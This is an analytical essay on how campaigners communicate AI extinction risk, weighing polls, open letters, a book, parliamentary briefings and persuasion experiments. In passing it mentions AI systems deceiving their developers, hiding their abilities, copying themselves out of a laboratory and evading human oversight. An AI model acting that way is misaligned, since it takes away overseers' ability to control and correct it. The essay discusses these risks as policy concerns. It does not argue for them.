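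Privacy seems to work in a similar way. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* describes a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults, in which 42% said they deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security concerns. Limiting use is a sensible response for someone worried about her own data, but it also gives her less reason to campaign, because she has already done something about the problem.

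People who want the government to act on jobs may want measures that have little to do with superintelligence. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports another King's College London survey, in which 57% of the public expected AI to cause widespread unemployment. More than half of every group surveyed, from students to employers, supported guaranteed retraining and a tax on companies that replace workers with AI. Those measures could help many people without making a dangerous system safer. But two-thirds of the public also wanted AI companies to be closely regulated even if that slowed development, which is closer to what people worried about catastrophe are asking for.

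The survey can't show whether fear for jobs produced the support for regulation, since people might hold the two views for separate reasons. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, warnings about jobs didn't raise support for limits on automation, which is a reason to doubt that the fear produced the support.

Some apparent agreement may come from ambiguous words. One campaigner who talks to American voters about AI was surprised by how readily they accept that companies "could lose control over it". A sceptic replied that most of them are thinking of employers and governments that use AI in ways ordinary people can't stop, and wouldn't think of AI taking over the world outside a conversation about films. The campaigner doesn't need voters to share his whole view of the danger, and he may be right not to press the point if he is asking them to vote for a candidate who would make AI companies pay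 for mass damage. If he is asking them to support a ban on superintelligence, their responses will show fairly soon which kind of loss of control they meant.

In April 2026, the British think tank IPPR saw a growing anti-AI coalition, with protests over extreme risks, copyright disputes, campaigns for children's safety and a movement to boycott ChatGPT. But being angry with the same companies doesn't yet make these groups a coalition. A Social Change Lab author, writing in Waging Nonviolence (2025), described earlier campaigns against AI as scattered and local. Campaigners against facial recognition, for example, won bans in cities such as San Francisco without starting a movement about AI's larger risks. Fights over data centres have been much bigger, but few of the opponents in the Talking Points Memo survey gave distrust of AI as their reason.

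The strategy works only if enough people recruited over jobs go on to demand limits on superintelligence. Suppose, generously, that Social Change Lab's index is proportional to the number of people who act. A campaign about jobs, which scores 58, would then recruit about four times as many people as a campaign about extinction, which scores 14. If everyone recruited by the extinction campaign goes on to demand limits, the jobs campaign produces more people demanding them only if more than 24% of its recruits do the same. That share is possible, but nobody has measured the real one.

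The effect of starting with familiar harms would be fairly easy to measure. Researchers could have some people read about jobs, others about extinction, and others about both in each order, while a last group reads nothing. They would then offer everyone two petitions, one for retraining and one for limits on superintelligence. The second petition matters because a single petition for "AI regulation" would let each signer imagine the regulation they like best.

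### Bait and switch

A campaign that recruits people with one cause and uses their support for another risks being accused of bait and switch. A mother who joins a group to keep chatbots away from her children might learn six months later that it is using her name to lobby for an international halt. Even if she agrees with the halt, she may feel used. A journalist who finds an internal memo about "entry points" would have an easy story, which AI companies would gladly repeat.

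Some people who care about present harms reject the extinction claim. One of them, replying to the essay about extinction and first sentences, said he would never join a movement devoted only to extinction, because he thinks the arguments are wrong and help AI companies with their marketing. He would join one that dealt with damage he can see. Groups worried about catastrophe could work with him on a shared demand, such as independent testing, and be open about why each side wants it, as political coalitions often do. But these groups could not honestly count him as a supporter of a halt.

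Starting with familiar harms isn't dishonest in itself. In Engagious's script, the speaker mentions catastrophe before asking for anything, so a listener who agrees to the measures knows what the speaker fears. The measures include government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of worrying incidents and a way to shut AI down in a crisis. Participants in the first round supported all the measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner seeking measures like these therefore doesn't need to hide a fear of catastrophe, and has little need to persuade people to share it.

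The case for leaving catastrophe until later is that voters have to care about an issue before the details of policy matter. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public ranks an issue low, officials and organised interests decide it among themselves, and at present the AI industry is richer and better organised than its critics. An advocate can draft an excellent law on superintelligence and get nowhere because no legislator fears how voters will react if they ignore it. If stories about children force legislators to deal with AI, experts can then offer them good laws.

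But public pressure doesn't guarantee a law. Large American protests for gun control have produced little federal legislation. According to the essay, AI is different because anger about it crosses party lines. That anger has been bipartisan so far, but this could change quickly if one party adopted the cause.

### Winning the wrong law

The strategy also depends on whether laws about present harms would help against larger ones. Trippenbach and colleagues give the example of suicides linked to chatbots. A government that wants to prevent them might require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also help against catastrophic risks. They compare this to environmental policy, in which separate worries about air, wildlife and energy eventually became one political cause.

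*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives a more recent example. A coroner found that harmful online content had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a British girl, and her father campaigned for change. The Online Safety Act that followed covered much more than her case, and the government later extended it to AI chatbots. The Act has also survived court action and a repeal petition with more than half a million signatures. The essay attributes its survival to cross-party support for child safety.

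This is good evidence that a law about one harm can be extended to others. But the extensions covered other ways in which online services hurt their users, and a chatbot that encourages self-harm is fairly similar to a social network that does. Preventing an AI system from deceiving its developers, or from copying itself out of a laboratory, is a different kind of problem. A regulator set up to protect children would have some useful powers, such as inspecting a model and perhaps blocking its release, but it might not employ anyone who could tell whether the model was hiding its abilities.

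In 2025, California passed a law on AI companions and another, SB 53, that makes developers of the most advanced systems publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. Legislators can evidently handle both kinds of law in one session. That doesn't mean the first helped to pass the second, and the link between narrow harms and rules for the most advanced AI is, by the essay's own account, the least proven part of its argument.

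Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the plan could fail. Legislators might respond to a child's death with age limits or parental controls, and the public might be satisfied. Companies could also describe the whole campaign as a moral panic. Trippenbach and colleagues say campaigners would have to deliberately link each case to broader rules. That work would have to continue after the first victory, when supporters are most likely to stop campaigning.

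A narrow campaign occasionally achieves, unintentionally, something that people worried about catastrophe want. According to the essay, local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of data centre construction in 2025. If companies can't easily build elsewhere, neighbours worried about noise and water may have slowed the growth of AI more than any campaign about extinction has. If they can, the opposition will mainly move the data centres, and their noise, to other places.

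The two sets of aims are most likely to conflict over a halt. A great deal of money now depends on AI's growth, and stopping it suddenly could cause a recession. People who joined a campaign to protect their jobs would then have a good reason to oppose the halt, and they would have learned from the campaign to put their jobs first.

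## Stating the extinction claim directly

Some advocates think campaigners should open with extinction rather than work up to it. They can do this without defending a forecast, because saying that AI could kill everyone doesn't require saying when. The best-known attempts are a sentence that hundreds of experts signed in 2023, a book from September 2025, and a call for a prohibition a month later. In studies, people who read or hear a direct warning tend to become more worried. It is harder to get people to listen to the warning, or to do anything afterwards.

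### One sentence from the experts

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies and scientists who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, but none of Meta's leaders. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a longer preamble, which said that people find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a short statement might open up discussion.

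The statement gives no date, probability, cause of death or policy, which made it easy to sign. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2027 could sign it alongside someone who expected it in 2080 and a chief executive who meant to keep building it. But a reader who accepts the statement doesn't learn what to do or how soon. It also doesn't address the view that AI isn't a threat yet, which about a fifth of the doubters in Rethink Priorities' survey held.

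The comparison with pandemics partly makes up for the missing date. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, noted that pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19 and argued that it wasn't too early to prepare for AI. Governments can stockpile masks without knowing the year of the next pandemic. He used nuclear war to make a different point, that countries have managed to cooperate against a shared danger. But people have lived through a pandemic and seen pictures of Hiroshima, but not an AI catastrophe, and many of those who rejected the statement also rejected the comparison.

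Trippenbach and colleagues think the statement won more public and media attention than any similar warning, but they found little sign that it increased interest in regulation. Another measure suggests a small effect. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports surveys that asked Americans to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. The share who mentioned AI without a prompt was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023 and 15% in April 2024. The statement came out between the last two surveys. If each had about 300 participants, chance could easily explain the three-point rise between them.

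The share then reached 24% in December 2025 and 34% after the summer of 2026. The Observatory suspects that faster AI progress and the summer's incidents caused the latest rise. It calls its method rough, and it recruits participants through Prolific, a website whose users are not a representative sample of Americans.

Many more people agree with the statement when someone shows it to them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed, and a 2024 survey in which about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did.

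The statement may have been more useful to campaigners than to the public. Leticia García Martínez briefs British legislators for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she explains that if she says AI poses an extinction risk, she has to prove it herself, and she has no authority on the subject. So she hands over the list of signatories and lets the legislator read the names. When some legislators object that the chief executives are hyping their products, she mentions the scientists on the list, and the employees who gave up large sums to speak out.

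### If, not when

Yudkowsky and Soares make the much stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They put the chance of catastrophe close to 100% if superintelligence is built, but don't say how likely it is to be built by any particular year.

On the If Anyone Builds It website, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* distinguishes "easy calls" from "hard calls" and counts the date as a hard one. Its main example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have known that the first test was six years away. It also gives examples of experts who expected advances later than they came. In one, superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International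 Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI reached it in July 2025.

Szilard's example is less helpful than it looks, because the letter he drafted for Albert Einstein to sign gave President Roosevelt two reasons to hurry, even though it didn't name a year. It said that a nuclear chain reaction could almost certainly be achieved "in the immediate future", and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had seized.

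Yudkowsky and Soares need something similar. Someone can accept their whole conditional claim and still do nothing because she thinks nobody will build superintelligence in her lifetime. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* answers that the date will probably stay uncertain until superintelligence is imminent or already exists, so governments must act before they know how long they have. This argument works only if there is a real chance that they don't have long. MIRI adds that its best guess is "probably not long", which is a timeline claim, though a vague one.

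The words "current techniques", which the title leaves out, also make the claim depend on when superintelligence is built. If it is forty years away, researchers may build it with methods nobody has thought of yet, and the claim as written doesn't cover that case.

Collier's *More Was Possible* takes the danger from superintelligence seriously, but she thinks the book's certainty depends on AI improving so abruptly that people get only one chance to make it safe. She complains that the book gives this premise two sentences in the introduction and never defends it. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't need the premise. If she is right, the book can avoid giving a date for superintelligence but must still forecast how suddenly it will arrive, which is about as hard.

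Leaving out the date does protect the claim from being proved wrong when the date passes. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari doesn't think this failed prediction settles anything, since a person can be overconfident and a serial prophet of doom and still be right.

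### A prohibition with conditions

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), gives two conditions for lifting the ban: scientists must broadly agree that companies can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support building it. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, alongside Prince Harry and Hinton. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety later reported over 50,000.

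The text never mentions extinction, though the press release does, at the end of a list that starts with economic displacement and includes lost liberty and dignity. Signatories could therefore bring their own reasons. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and turns people into "slop junkies", while the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the developers themselves see a significant chance of extinction. This is the least direct of the three statements, because it makes the request that the catastrophe claim would justify without stating the claim.

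A ban on superintelligence that lasts until scientists agree it can be built safely has no fixed end date. The 2023 pause letter asked for six months, and once they had passed, anyone could ask what had gone wrong. An open-ended ban also seems like a small concession to people who doubt the near date, because someone who thinks superintelligence is fifty years away gives up nothing today by agreeing not to build it.

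Warning of extinction without giving a timeline becomes harder once an advocate proposes a policy that someone has to enforce. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A person who thinks the danger is fifty years away will probably find that absurd, so an advocate proposing such a rule also has to argue that the danger is near.

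Signatories also disagree about what the open letter asks for. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory described it in Asia Times as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The ambiguity is harmless in an open letter, but a legislator would have to choose between the two readings.

In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who didn't choose the status quo, which would include people who wanted slightly more regulation and people with no opinion, so the 64% is a better figure to quote.

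### Candour and certainty

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argues that advocates weaken their warnings by hedging. People pick up social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone teaches listeners to find the belief shameful. Soares also calls mild requests "fishy", because a speaker who expected everyone to die would hardly ask for an annual report. Such a request suggests that the speaker doesn't believe the warning or wants something else.

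Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file yearly safety reports. He had advised the drafters to be explicit about extinction and to ask for much stronger rules. They didn't, the legislature weakened the bill further, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares drew a different conclusion from how politicians talked about regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz worried about falling behind China, and J.D. Vance worried that regulation would protect established companies from competition. Soares concluded that they had never heard the warning about extinction and thought they were discussing an ordinary industry. He admits that the same events fit both explanations.

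He also describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, which he thought could start in as little as three years.

Soares is probably right about private conversations like that one, where a vague answer wastes the chance to discuss what both people fear. The argument about mild requests is weaker, because legislators know that people ask for what they can get, and few would assume that a campaigner who wants safety tests is happy with everything else. A small request looks odd only when it comes with an enormous warning. Participants in Engagious's focus groups supported testing and incident reports whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so modest requests didn't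 seem to make them suspicious.

His evidence that candour works comes mostly from endorsements of the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. That is impressive for a book with such a title. But most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. They risked nothing by praising it privately, and some may just have been polite.

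The opposing argument is that certainty puts people off. The medical editor Euan Lawson almost blushed to repeat the book's message because it sounded so "melodramatic" (Lawson (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). A reviewer at I'd Rather Be Writing enjoyed the book but found its absolute statements a little off-putting. Someone replying to Soares's essay warned that when a speaker treats a contentious claim as obvious, listeners may wonder whether he thinks they are idiots, and won't feel free to ask why he believes it. These reactions come from only a few people, all of whom had chosen to read about AI.

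Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate candour from certainty. Soares says courage concerns what a person says, not the tone, and that a person can show it while politely telling a senator that he needn't agree. Someone who puts the risk at 20% is being candid when she says 20%. One reader who rejects the book's conclusion supports his advice on those terms. She can say plainly that there is a real threat and that society is doing too little about it, without claiming that everyone will die.

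This doesn't help Soares himself, whose honest estimate is so high that stating it makes him sound certain. In his earlier exchange with Carlsmith, though, his conditional estimate came to about 90%. It may have risen since, but someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of survival can say so, and would probably lose fewer listeners than someone who says there is none.

### What campaigners report from Parliament

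Since late 2024, ControlAI has told British legislators directly that AI poses a risk of extinction. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls that the MPs and staff who saw the group's draft statement all said nobody would sign something that used the word "extinction". More than 100 legislators had done so by February 2026. The first ten were the hardest to get, and the work became easier after 40 or 50, when supporters began introducing their colleagues.

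The statement is more cautious than the group's account of it suggests. Its first sentence reports that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and chief executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority, which is true whether or not the signatory agrees with them. It then says directly that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to deliver binding regulation it had already promised. So the campaign succeeded with the frightening word "extinction" and a fairly mild request, a combination Soares finds fishy. García Martínez says the group began arguing for a prohibition only as legislators came to understand the problem.

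She also thinks sounding sure does little good in Parliament, where everyone is trying to influence someone. She recommends admitting the limits of one's expertise and saying how certain one is of each claim. Her experience therefore supports naming extinction openly, but not the book's tone.

These are a campaigner's assessments of her own work. She knows legislators are too polite to call a briefing stupid, so she judges by what they do afterwards, and signatures are better evidence than compliments. But the people who signed had already agreed to meet a group that warns about AI. ControlAI also didn't show half of the legislators a version without the word "extinction", and that version might have attracted twice as many signatures.

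lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. They belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest. By their count, ControlAI had 125 signatories after 16 months, with about three staff working on Parliament, and nearly half of the legislators who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. That is about 94 signatures a year, against roughly 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign they consider the closest match. But an earlier climate campaign, the Big Ask, got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion and a law passed within three and a half years. ControlAI's supporters had tabled an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency, and by May 2026 the House of Commons had not yet considered it.

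ControlAI can't claim all the credit for what Parliament did next, because legislators were also hearing warnings from elsewhere. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate on controlling advanced AI quotes the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on future systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

Fortune (2026) counted more than 125 supporters that July. ControlAI's statement gives no date for superintelligence, but the magazine wrote in its first paragraph that it could be as little as three years away. In its press release, the Future of Life Institute likewise said that leading experts thought it was less than ten years away. Advocates can't keep a date out of the coverage by leaving it out of their statement, and they may be held responsible for the prediction if it proves wrong.

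### What happens when people listen

The Existential Risk Observatory gave 500 American and Dutch adults an article or a video about extinction from AI, in ten groups of 50. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos worked better than articles. On average, 40% of participants moved AI up their list of likely causes of extinction or mentioned it for the first time, with a range of 26% to 64% depending on the article or video.

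The rise is about five times what AI Impacts got from a single short argument, perhaps because a whole article or video has more room to persuade. But the Observatory had no control group. All participants answered the same questions just before and just after a warning, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. The Observatory also didn't check how long the effect lasted.

For her master's research at Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles she had written or, in the control group, nothing. All three articles explained that AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One was frightening throughout, one emphasised promising ways to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

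The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk most. After reading it, 9% called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. It also raised support for a six-month pause most, although readers found it less credible than the other articles. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article increased that support most, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be chance. Readers of the hopeful article were more inclined to think regulation would work, which may matter more than how frightened they are.

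Roniger asks readers to be cautious because she tested many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, and she acknowledges that the articles differed in other ways too. Her study tested fear rather than certainty, so it can't show how people would react to being told flatly that everyone will die.

A public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 came closer to that. Soares presented the book's argument for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had gathered beforehand, and the audience had another 13 minutes. Attendees could answer an anonymous survey before and after the event, and Kestin and Soares matched the two sets of answers for 89 of the roughly 180 people who came.

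Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. The median overstates the change because respondents chose from seven ranges, so it could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 gave the same answer.

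| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved most, as one would expect if the arguments themselves made a difference. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people. The most promising result for advocates seems to be that the Harvard audience became more worried even though it heard objections, which Soares answered. In AI Impacts' first round, where nobody answered the counterarguments, participants who read them mostly lowered their estimates.

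The evidence is still weak. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate began at 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. The study had no control group. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been less likely to fill in the second. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, and people who had just listened to him for an hour may have felt some pressure to agree, even anonymously.

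These results are consistent with extinction's last place in the message tests. People at Harvard gave the argument an hour, and in the other studies researchers recruited people to read or watch it. In Seismic's test, a single line about extinction competed with lines about jobs and children. An argument can persuade people who hear it in full and still do worse than other messages when each gets one line. If everyone at Harvard moved at the same rate as the 89, the event made about 60 people more worried. That is a small result for a national campaign, which can't give every voter an hour with the author, but it could be a very good one in a parliament, where a few hundred people make the laws and many will accept a 45-minute meeting.

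Concern about extinction can also rise substantially and still rank last. According to Neuroscience News, this happened in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which used only headlines. Overall, participants remained much more concerned about immediate harms.

Getting people to act is a separate problem. Roniger's frightening and hopeful articles both made people only slightly more inclined to read about AI risk or bring it up with someone, and nobody checked whether they did. Kestin and Soares didn't ask their audience to do anything. García Martínez noticed the difficulty when a legislator stopped her halfway through a briefing to ask how he could help. He was "very aware" of the problem but didn't know what to do next. She now brings up practical steps much earlier.
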